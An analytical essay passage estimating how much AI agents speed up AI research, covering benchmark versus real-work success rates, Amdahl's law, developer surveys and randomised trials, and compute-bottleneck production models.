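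Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if another copy of Claude judges that Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Comparing this rate with OpenAI's 35% can't show which company has the better agents, because Anthropic groups tasks by difficulty, not length.

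### Why real work and benchmarks disagree

Forecasters often rely on an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR measures time horizons on a set of test tasks. In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that these measurements and the forecasts built on them greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

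Naam used data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's tasks. He found that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He compared these 80% time horizons with an estimate from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models that METR has tested, the 80% time horizon roughly doubled with every five points on that index. Extending this pattern to current models gave horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's real figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also argues that the gap is growing.

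Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, finds no significant acceleration of AI R&D from end to end, although AI is automating some parts of it.

Some of Naam's gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, while an expert who already knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. Naam acknowledges that a tenfold difference isn't enough to close the gap. It would still cut the gap from 33 and 41 times to about three and four.

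The horizon also depends on the choice of 80% as the success threshold. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a horizon of 16 minutes is compatible with finishing 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. The table below gives a rough illustration, using an S-shaped (logistic) curve fitted to OpenAI's two success rates for each month. The rates are placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, near the middle of each range, and the bottom row extrapolates well beyond the data.

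| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2× |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 2.7× |
| Task length at 50% success | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes | 2.6× |
| Task length at 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | 1.3× |

On these estimates, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the four-month doubling that Anthropic reports for benchmark tasks. The 80% horizon hardly changed. Naam's claim that success on real work is much lower than benchmarks imply is well supported, but the claim that the gap is growing seems to depend heavily on whether the 50% or 80% threshold is used.

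Real tasks fail for reasons mostly unrelated to their length, such as a vague request, a broken tool or an impossible problem. Benchmark designers remove most such tasks. If one in ten of OpenAI's tasks was impossible, excluding those would raise the October estimate at 80% from 16 minutes to 26. Naam's figure for OpenAI already includes a similar adjustment, so its match with the table is partly a coincidence.

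The right threshold depends on the question. Someone who wants to leave agents unattended needs to know which tasks they do reliably, and even an 80% success rate may be too low. In research, where people can often check a result and try again, an agent that succeeds half the time can save a lot of work.

### Tests of unaided research

Companies and outside researchers also give AI predefined problems and see how far it gets alone. The results range from far better than people's to very poor.

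Anthropic tests each Claude model it releases by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code, which must still pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The test covers one narrow job with a fixed goal, so Claude can't necessarily make Anthropic's real training runs 52 times as fast. Engineers have presumably already found many of the easy speedups there.

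In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so the high score was partly specific to the test.

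**Choosing the next step** comes closer to research judgement. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

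As Anthropic points out, the comparison favors Claude, because it includes only cases where the researcher's choice had room for improvement. Suppose one in ten research decisions is like this. If Claude did better than the researcher on 64% of those, it would improve about six decisions in every hundred. But if it did worse on a tenth of the other ninety, it would make nine decisions worse. The improvement between models is more informative than the 64%, because all the models were tested on the same cases. With 129 cases, though, each score has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

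AI has done much worse when the problem was open-ended and the answer had to be a new research paper. In July 2026, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on two such problems, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* summarises their study. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main questions. Agents then had six days, and thousands of dollars of computing power and model use, to answer them. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online. The same researchers reviewed the results and rejected both.

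The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped these after testing them on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. AI reviewers warned them about many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

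Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The same models might have done better with different software around them, since some of the failures involved managing time and money. The researchers, known sceptics of rapid self-improvement, discuss their possible biases and brought in collaborators with other views. The logs are stronger evidence than the two rejections because they record specific mistakes that don't depend on a reviewer's taste.

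### Checkable and open-ended work

The biggest difference between the successes and the failures is whether the agent could check its own progress. When Claude tries to make code faster, it can time each change and see at once whether it worked. It can try hundreds of ideas, discard the bad ones and build on the rest. It doesn't need good judgement about which idea to try first, because a bad guess wastes little time.

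Being able to check results can greatly raise an agent's chance of success. If each idea has a 5% chance of working, an agent that can test 50 independent ideas has a 92% chance of finding at least one that works. An agent that can't tell which ideas work and must pick one has a 5% chance. Checkable tasks are also easier to train on, because reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt.

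Open-ended research seldom provides a score. If an experiment gives a disappointing result, the idea may be wrong, the data may be poor, or the code may have a bug. A researcher has to decide which is most likely and whether another week of work is worthwhile. The agents in the July study went wrong in making these decisions. OpenAI's claims for its own agents also don't cover open-ended research. In September it announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

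People disagree about how much this matters for AI progress. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents do well. Kapoor and colleagues expect agents to speed up progress on checkable goals such as efficiency, but doubt that this will lead to broad self-improvement. The effect depends partly on how much open-ended research people can turn into checkable tasks. A researcher who has chosen a question and a good way to score the answers can often hand the rest to an agent.

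Failing a test of unaided research is weak evidence about whether AI is speeding research up, because such tests remove the person who would normally correct the agent. A researcher working with the agents in the July study could have pointed out that the data were poor and told them to keep going. Suppose a project takes 30 hours of decisions and 70 hours of coding and running experiments. If agents cut the 70 hours to 10 but can't make the decisions, the project takes 40 hours instead of 100, but they would still fail at doing it alone. The failures matter much more for forecasts of research that runs without people.

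OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. According to Infobae, one researcher said the main idea was their own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change.

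## How automated tasks change a researcher's productivity

The time a researcher gains from automation depends on how much of the working week the automated tasks used to take and how much faster they go now. In one incident Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to a single debugging flag in about two hours. This would normally have taken two to three days, so Claude was roughly ten times as fast. But if an engineer spends 5% of the week on such emergencies, handling them all ten times as fast shortens the week by only 4.5%.

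### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point about computers in 1967, and the formula that bears his name works equally well for people. Take a job that lasts T hours without AI. AI makes a fraction f of those hours go s times as fast and leaves the rest alone. The rest still takes (1 − f) × T hours, and the faster part now takes f × T ÷ s. Dividing the old total by the new one gives Amdahl's law:

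speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

The speedup can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − f), however large s becomes. If AI does half of a job instantly, the other half still takes as long as before, so the whole job goes at most twice as fast.

In Anthropic's automation index, Claude leads 26% of the work and collaborates on at least another 64%. Suppose these were shares of a researcher's hours before AI. If the 26% now takes no time, the researcher is 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also doubles the researcher's speed on another 64%, the same work takes 10% + 32% = 42% of the time it used to, which makes the researcher 2.4 times as fast.

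The index, as published, doesn't supply these hours. Work that makes up 26% of the index could have taken 10% of people's hours or 50%. On its own, that would change the 1.35 to 1.1 or 2. The automation levels also don't give the time saved, so the speeds in the example are guesses too. Other guesses give quite different answers:

| The 26% that Claude leads | The 64% on which Claude collaborates | Total speedup |
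|---|---|---|
| Takes no time | No faster | 1.35× |
| Takes no time | 1.25 times as fast | 1.6× |
| Takes a fifth of the old time, for supervision | Twice as fast | 2.1× |
| Takes no time | Twice as fast | 2.4× |
| Takes no time | Four times as fast | 3.8× |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the 64% of work done in collaboration with AI, not the automated 26% that news coverage concentrated on. The total speedup is 2.1 if supervising the automated work takes a fifth of the old time and 2.4 if it takes none, but it ranges from 1.35 to 3.8 depending on the speed of the collaborative work.

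### More of what is cheap

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same amounts. In practice, they do more of the tasks that have become quicker. METR (2026), in a note on task substitution, gives the example of an engineer who writes documents and pull requests (batches of code changes that colleagues review before merging). Each document or pull request takes an hour, and the engineer does four of each in an eight-hour day. AI then halves the time a pull request takes.

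The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33, which matches Amdahl's law. The engineer spends the two spare hours on more pull requests and finishes the day with four documents and eight pull requests. That work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the uplift measured on the new tasks is 1.5.

The gain in value is between 1.33 and 1.5. With AI, the engineer could have done 1.33 times as much of the old mix of tasks, and would only pick a different mix if it were at least as valuable, so the gain is at least 1.33. Without AI, the engineer could have done the new mix at two-thirds of the scale, but chose the old one. The old day was therefore worth at least two-thirds as much as the new day, so the gain is at most 1.5. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, the gain is 1.41.

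*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves the general result, assuming that doing twice as much of everything is twice as valuable and that people choose the best mix of tasks. METR notes that real people act on what they believe AI saves them, that these beliefs may be wrong, and that such mistakes could even reverse the order.

The range widens as AI gets better. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the uplift is 1.67 on the old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on the new tasks. Amdahl's law gives the 1.67, which leaves out nearly half of the gain in value. A researcher who thinks "this week's work would have taken me three weeks" is estimating the 3, which overstates the gain.

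Cunningham and Whitfill call the worst case a "Cadillac task", a task people do only because AI has made it easy. One of the two began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Work that would have taken him months now took minutes, but he had never thought such apps worth much effort, so the gain in value was modest.

Even a few hours of such work can distort an estimate. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the website would have taken 120 hours and the rest of the week's work the same 36 hours, for a total of 156 hours and an apparent uplift of 3.9. If the website matters less than what the academic would otherwise have done in those four hours, the week was less valuable than before.

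This limits what anyone can learn from logs of AI use. METR (2026) estimated from transcripts that Claude Code made seven of its technical staff 1.5 to 13 times faster on the tasks they used it for, and treated those numbers as a soft upper bound on the true uplift. Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long engineers' output would have taken without AI. It also calls the result an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

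Estimates based on broad task categories can overstate how much AI raises productivity. Tamkin and McCrory estimated in 2025 that people used Claude for about 11% of work tasks in the US economy, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%. They calculated a productivity gain of about 17% from this. METR thinks the figure is probably too high, because people may give Claude only the parts of a category where it helps most. Someone who has Claude draft a memo five times as fast doesn't necessarily do all their paperwork five times as fast. Any index that rates "writing experiment code" as one task could have the same problem.

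### Time spent on the AI itself

Using AI also creates work. Someone has to write the instructions, read what comes back, fix it and make sure that ten agents aren't changing the same file. If this takes a fraction h of the old working time, Amdahl's law becomes

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s + h)

In the example with a speedup of 2.4, an overhead h of 10% lowers the speedup to 1.9, and an h of 58% eliminates it. The overhead matters more as AI improves, because the same extra hours are a larger share of the work time that remains.

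Human review of code is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, which now has an automated Claude reviewer check every change before it merges. In a retrospective test, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site. It saves people some reading but leaves them many bugs to find. Anthropic's staff are also producing far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, and choosing among them takes time.

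### Why the share of work done by AI is a poor guide to uplift

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objected that the "fraction of work done by AIs" is a nearly useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. In an extreme case, a researcher works 40 hours a week exactly as before, and agents add work that would have taken a person 360 hours. AI is then doing 90% of the work, regardless of how valuable the extra work is. The uplift is 1 if the extra work is worthless and 10 if it is as valuable per hour as the researcher's own.

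The commenter thought serial labour acceleration was better, since it measures how much faster people would have to work to make up for losing AI. But it is still imperfect, because people working four times as fast without AI would still find code slow to write relative to other tasks, so they would write less of it and do more of other things. A company can therefore value faster people and AI equally, yet get very different work from them.

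The objection is right about converting a share into an uplift, though the share still matters for oversight.

### From eight times the code to an uplift

Kwa's estimate from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code tries to account for the way people shift their time. Kwa starts with a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas:

research value = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at a half, roughly the median answer from people Kwa has asked. Kwa assumes that AI doesn't help with other work, such as thinking, writing and discussion. Eight times as much code then makes research 8^0.5 = 2.83 times as valuable.

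The formula makes an assumption about the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one input can stand in for another. At zero, code and other work are like left and right shoes, and extra code is worthless without more thinking to match. At high values they are more like butter and margarine. Cobb-Douglas sets the elasticity at one. Kwa also uses a more general formula, in which σ is the elasticity and g is how many times faster researchers can code:

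uplift = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

With σ at zero, this is exactly Amdahl's law. Nobody outside Anthropic knows σ or g, but only some combinations of them would lead researchers to produce eight times as much code:

| Elasticity (σ) | Coding speedup needed (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
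| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time away from coding, so only an enormous coding speedup can explain all the extra code. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speedup is enough to explain the increase. The calculated uplift is nearly the same in both cases.

Amdahl's law can't explain the eightfold rise. If researchers spent half their time coding and always needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would let them do only twice as much of both. So either the additional code is useful in itself, as Kwa's argument requires, or people are writing a lot of code that does little for research.

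The narrow range of results is partly luck. Kwa shows that the choice of σ matters least when code output has grown by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to the eightfold growth assumed here. If code output had grown thirtyfold, Kwa's formula would give results from 3.5 to 8.5 for elasticities between 0.5 and 2, so the method will become less informative if code output keeps rising. The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa fixes for simplicity, than to σ. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, the Cobb-Douglas uplift is 1.9, and if they spent 70%, it is 4.3.

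Kwa then considers why the extra code might be worth less than the old code. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, and allowing for this lowers the estimated uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten software developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

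Kwa thinks wordiness is unlikely to explain most of the rise in code per person, because most of the rise came after AI was already writing most of the code. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and eight times in the quarter after that. Newer Claude models also don't seem much wordier than the ones they replaced. However, Kwa's assumption that AI helps only with code is probably too pessimistic. If AI also makes other work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

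Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, agrees that an uplift of two is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single metric. Rush suggests that the code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that perhaps half of it has very little value. That would leave about 2.5 times as much real code, and Kwa's simplest formula would then give an uplift of only 1.6. Rush also doubts that the figures cover the right people, because they include everyone who contributed code in the past year, even those who work on products rather than research.

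A deeper difficulty is that Kwa's method assumes researchers divide their time sensibly, because it infers the value of code from how they choose to spend that time. But coding with agents can be fun, and managers can easily see merged code, so people may write more code than is good for research. Someone who doubts that code can replace so much thinking could take the eightfold rise as evidence that researchers are misjudging how to spend their time. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing how its researchers' use of time has changed and by having reviewers rate a sample of the new code.

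These objections make a range of about 1.5 to 3 easier to defend than Kwa's central estimate of 2.5. The upper end requires most of the new code to be useful, or AI to help a lot with other work.

### What researchers report

Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless, which should have excluded most Cadillac tasks.

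For someone doing the same tasks as before, four times the output is a very strong claim. It means that the work takes a quarter of the time it used to, including meetings, reading and thinking. By Amdahl's law, if AI didn't help with a tenth of the job, it would have to make the rest six times as fast. Claude was leading less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D in February, so nearly all of the gain would have had to come from work that people were still directing closely. That is possible, since an agent under close direction can write in minutes what takes a person hours, but needing so much of the gain to come from such work is also a reason to suspect that the estimates were high.

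Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than survey respondents reported, because many of them may not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current tasks would take without AI, which would inflate their estimates.

METR tried to avoid this in its own survey by asking about value in several ways. For example, it asked respondents how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them. The survey found median gains in value of 1.4x to 2x. The 349 respondents included researchers, engineers, academics and founders. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so those who did may be unusually interested in AI.

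METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey. They may be better calibrated because they know about the organisation's research on overestimates, or they may have learned what answer to expect. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

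Smaller surveys provide even weaker evidence. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report criticised the size, framing and coarse questions of an earlier staff survey, and said the results provided little evidence about overall risk.

### Measuring the effect with a trial

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial, which avoids relying on people's guesses about how they would have worked without AI. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks on their own projects, and randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Fortune reported that the result surprised both the developers and the researchers, Joel Becker and Nate Rush.

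The developers thought that AI had made them about 20% faster. A task that took 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but felt like about 80. The slowdown applied to early 2025 tools and to experts on code they already knew well, so this gap of roughly 40 percentage points is the more lasting finding. Respondents to METR's 2026 survey retrospectively estimated their March 2025 uplift at 1.3. The trial, which was running that month, measured a slowdown, though in a different group.

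How much to discount newer estimates depends on whether the error carries over in percentage points or as a ratio. A researcher who reports a fourfold speedup thinks each task takes 75% less time. If that figure is 40 percentage points too high, tasks take 35% less time, and the true speedup is about 1.5. If tasks instead take about 1.5 times as long as people think, as they did in the trial, the true speedup is about 2.7. The error may also have shrunk as people gained practice, since inexperience with AI was one likely cause of it.

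METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 2025 trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
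| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The follow-up results correspond to speedups of about 1.22 and 1.04, and both are compatible with no effect. But by then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without it. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made recruitment harder.

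These choices can hide most of the effect. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. If AI cuts five of them to nine hours each and the other five to two hours each, the developer is 1.8 times as fast overall. But if the developer leaves the five that AI speeds up most out of the trial, because doing them by hand would be miserable, the measured time saving is only 10%. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, because they worked on other things while they waited.

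*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data to look for larger gains within the tasks that developers did submit. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to make much shorter. The developer who seemed to gain most had a speedup of 25%. The large gains that some developers reported therefore didn't show up in this data, but developers had held back the tasks most likely to show them.

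METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed developers up, that the true effect was probably larger than the raw data suggest, and that this kind of trial has become unreliable. The follow-up seems to be the latest randomised trial of experienced developers, but its data predate the large rise in agent use at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. METR has considered several other designs. Short, intensive and better-paid experiments might persuade more developers to work without AI. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding some of their tasks, but the fixed tasks might not resemble real work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing would also prevent this, but even fewer AI enthusiasts might join.

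### From one researcher to a whole company

Even accurate estimates of individual uplift wouldn't necessarily show a company's uplift, because research projects pass from one person to another and the slowest person can hold up everyone else. Suppose four people each do three weeks of work, one after another, and AI makes three of them four times as fast but doesn't help the fourth. The project takes 5.25 weeks instead of 12, which is about 2.3 times as fast, but a survey of the four people would find a median uplift of four.

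Individuals can also save time by creating more work for their colleagues. An engineer who produces a change in two hours instead of ten saves eight hours. If the change is longer and harder to follow, and two colleagues each spend three extra hours reviewing it, the company saves only two. The engineer may not know about the six extra hours of review and may report a fivefold speedup in good faith.

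Some errors lead people to underestimate AI's contribution. When Claude fixed the fault that was crashing Anthropic's training jobs, it saved one engineer a few days of work and helped everyone waiting for those jobs to finish. Agents that work largely on their own may also produce work that no employee counts as their own. METR says that even a perfect measure of individual value would miss such contributions, along with changes in how a company organises its work.

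In Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift from the company's newest internal model at about 12, but METR considered this very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), this was partly because people had answered with little effort and partly because individual gains don't equal a speedup of the whole company. METR recommends that companies instead survey managers and productivity researchers, who may judge more accurately how much value employees are adding.

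In the wider software industry, too, time savings can fail to produce visible results. DX, which sells tools for measuring developer productivity, found that AI saved developers more than six hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that would let them do their old work about 1.18 times as fast. Yet the balance of their work between building new features and maintaining old ones hardly changed over the four quarters DX examined.

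## How researcher productivity changes the pace when computing power is limited

When researchers get three times as much done, their company's models don't usually improve three times as fast. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips, and a company doesn't gain chips when its staff think or code faster. People disagree a lot about how much this matters. In April 2026, one estimate was that AI would have to make researchers about five times as productive to double the pace of AI progress, and another was that it would have to make them about forty times as productive.

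### Why experiments hold research back

The computing power available for experiments limits AI research. Once every chip is busy, faster coding only lengthens the queue of experiments, unless researchers use the time they save to choose better ones.

More chips would clear the queue, but researchers would still have to wait for results, and they often need one result before deciding what to try next. If each test runs for five days and AI cuts the time to prepare it from five days to half a day, a chain of ten tests takes 55 days instead of 100. The project is less than twice as fast, even though preparation is ten times as fast. The company could shorten each test by spreading it over more chips, but only up to a point, because the chips have to keep exchanging data.

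Researchers also have to test promising ideas on large models before their company can rely on them, and those tests use a lot of computing power. In the system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave this as one reason its staff's productivity gains from AI did not fully translate into faster progress.

### Two formulas for research progress

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine into output. A simple one for AI research is the Cobb-Douglas form, which Kwa also used to combine code with other work:

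research progress = L^a × C^(1 − a)

Research progress here means the speed at which methods improve. Progress, research labour (L) and experiment compute (C) are each measured as multiples of their starting levels. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on labour.

If labour (L) and compute (C) both double, progress doubles. If only labour grows, C stays at 1 and progress is L^a. With a at 0.5, four times the labour gives twice the progress, and a hundred times gives ten times. Each doubling of labour speeds up research by the same factor, so in this formula extra labour always helps, however scarce chips are.

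That may be too optimistic. The constant-elasticity form allows for a hard limit:

research progress = [w × L^ρ + (1 − w) × C^ρ]^(1 ÷ ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

L and C mean the same as before. Labour has weight w and compute has weight 1 − w. The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is σ, and ρ is a rearrangement of σ that keeps the formula short. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

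With equal weights and σ at 0.5, ρ is −1. If compute doesn't change, the formula simplifies to 2L ÷ (L + 1). Four times the labour gives 8 ÷ 5, or 1.6 times the progress. Ten times the labour gives 1.8 times the progress, and no amount of labour gives more than twice. The arithmetic is the same as Amdahl's law for a job in which AI can speed up only half the work. The limit also depends on the weights, and would be 3.3 times if labour's weight were 70% instead of 50%.

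The table shows how much faster research becomes at several elasticities, with equal weights and no extra compute.

| Elasticity (σ) | 4× labour | 10× labour | 100× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1× | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.6× | 1.8× | 1.98× | 2× |
| 0.71 | 1.8× | 2.4× | 3.9× | 5.7× |
| 0.83 | 1.9× | 2.8× | 6× | 32× |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2× | 3.2× | 10× | No limit |
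| 2 | 2.25× | 4.3× | 30× | No limit |

With four times the labour, every elasticity in the table from 0.5 up gives a result between 1.6 and 2.25. Changing labour's weight, a, matters more, since raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 in the Cobb-Douglas formula raises the result from 1.5 to 2.6. The elasticity becomes decisive only when labour grows enormously, so AI's present effect on research is poor evidence of what would happen if AI did all of it.

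### How much labour would double the pace?

Anthropic estimated that the roughly fourfold productivity uplift its staff reported from Mythos Preview made overall progress less than twice as fast. Doubling the pace of progress through higher productivity alone would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger", or about 40-fold.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought that 40 was far too high. He took uplift to mean serial labour acceleration and used the Cobb-Douglas formula with a at 0.55. Four times the labour then makes methods improve 4^0.55 = 2.14 times as fast. He also assumed that two-thirds of AI progress comes from better methods and one-third from larger training runs, which extra labour doesn't speed up:

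overall progress = (2/3 × 2.14) + 1/3 = 1.76

Greenblatt rounds this to 1.75. For overall progress to double, methods would have to improve 2.5 times as fast, which takes 5.3 times the labour. He gives the 5.3 figure in the appendix of his post and writes "around 5x" in the main text.

He compared this with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will automate AI research. As he understood the model, each researcher would have to work about eight times as fast to double the pace of progress.

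One way to compare these claims is to find the power p for which overall progress equals labour^p:

| Claim | Labour | Overall progress | Implied power (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, for a fourfold acceleration | 4× | 1.75× | 0.40 |
| Greenblatt, for a doubling of progress | About 5× | 2× | 0.43 |
| AI Futures Project, as Greenblatt reads its model | About 8× | 2× | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | About 40× | 2× | 0.19 |

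With the more exact figure of 5.3, the second power is 0.42. Greenblatt's powers are below 0.55 because they describe overall progress, including the third of it that comes from training compute.

Under Greenblatt's formula, 40 times the labour would make overall progress 5.4 times as fast. But the constants are his guesses, and he finds values of a from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Over that range, doubling the pace of progress would take from 3.7 to 21 times the labour. Anthropic's figure of 40 times is still above this, but Greenblatt's uncertainty accounts for much of the gap between the two estimates.

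A harder compute limit could explain the rest. In the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights, σ at about 0.6, and Greenblatt's two-thirds share for methods, doubling overall progress takes about 40 times the labour. Four times the labour gives about 1.5 times the progress, not far from his 1.75. If Anthropic assumed something like this, it and Greenblatt mostly agreed about the effect of a fourfold uplift but disagreed about the effect of a much larger one. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this, because it gave its conclusion without its formula.

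They may also have been measuring different things. Anthropic's figure of four came from a survey, and Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that the true serial labour acceleration was that high. His best guess was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, and he had low confidence in both numbers. If staff overstated every gain by the same ratio, a survey answer of 40 would mean a true acceleration of about 15. If they overstated larger gains by more, the same answer could mean about five, and the two thresholds would agree.

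Under Greenblatt's formula, the labour estimate of 1.55 implies that methods improve 1.27 times as fast as they would without AI, and that overall progress is about 1.18 times as fast. The evidence on individual researchers best supports an uplift of about 1.5 to 3. If that uplift were equivalent to serial labour acceleration, the same formula would imply overall progress 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast as without AI.

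### What companies' spending reveals

Past spending on chips and staff can be used to estimate the elasticity. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers between 2014 and 2024. If companies can easily replace one with the other, they should have shifted strongly towards chips as the price fell, but if they need both in fixed proportions, the price should have made little difference to the mix.

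In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) applied this idea to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace compute and that there is no ceiling. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead of total computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value their model allows. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

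The two results differ because frontier models grew so quickly. Chip-hours became cheaper, but an experiment close to the size of the largest models needed many more chip-hours, so its cost rose faster than wages. The right elasticity therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of the full scale is as informative as a full-sized one, a company can run a thousand times as many with the same computing power.

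Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The data contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the computing power that companies spent on research is mostly unknown. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, so the second estimate can't show what happens when that number changes.

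There is some evidence against an elasticity of zero for near-frontier experiments. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of computing power over the previous decade, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If the number of these experiments had been the binding limit on progress, improvement in methods should have slowed, but the note argues that it didn't. The number of researchers was also growing, so extra labour may have made up for the lost experiments, though that would still count against an elasticity of zero.

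### Getting more from each experiment

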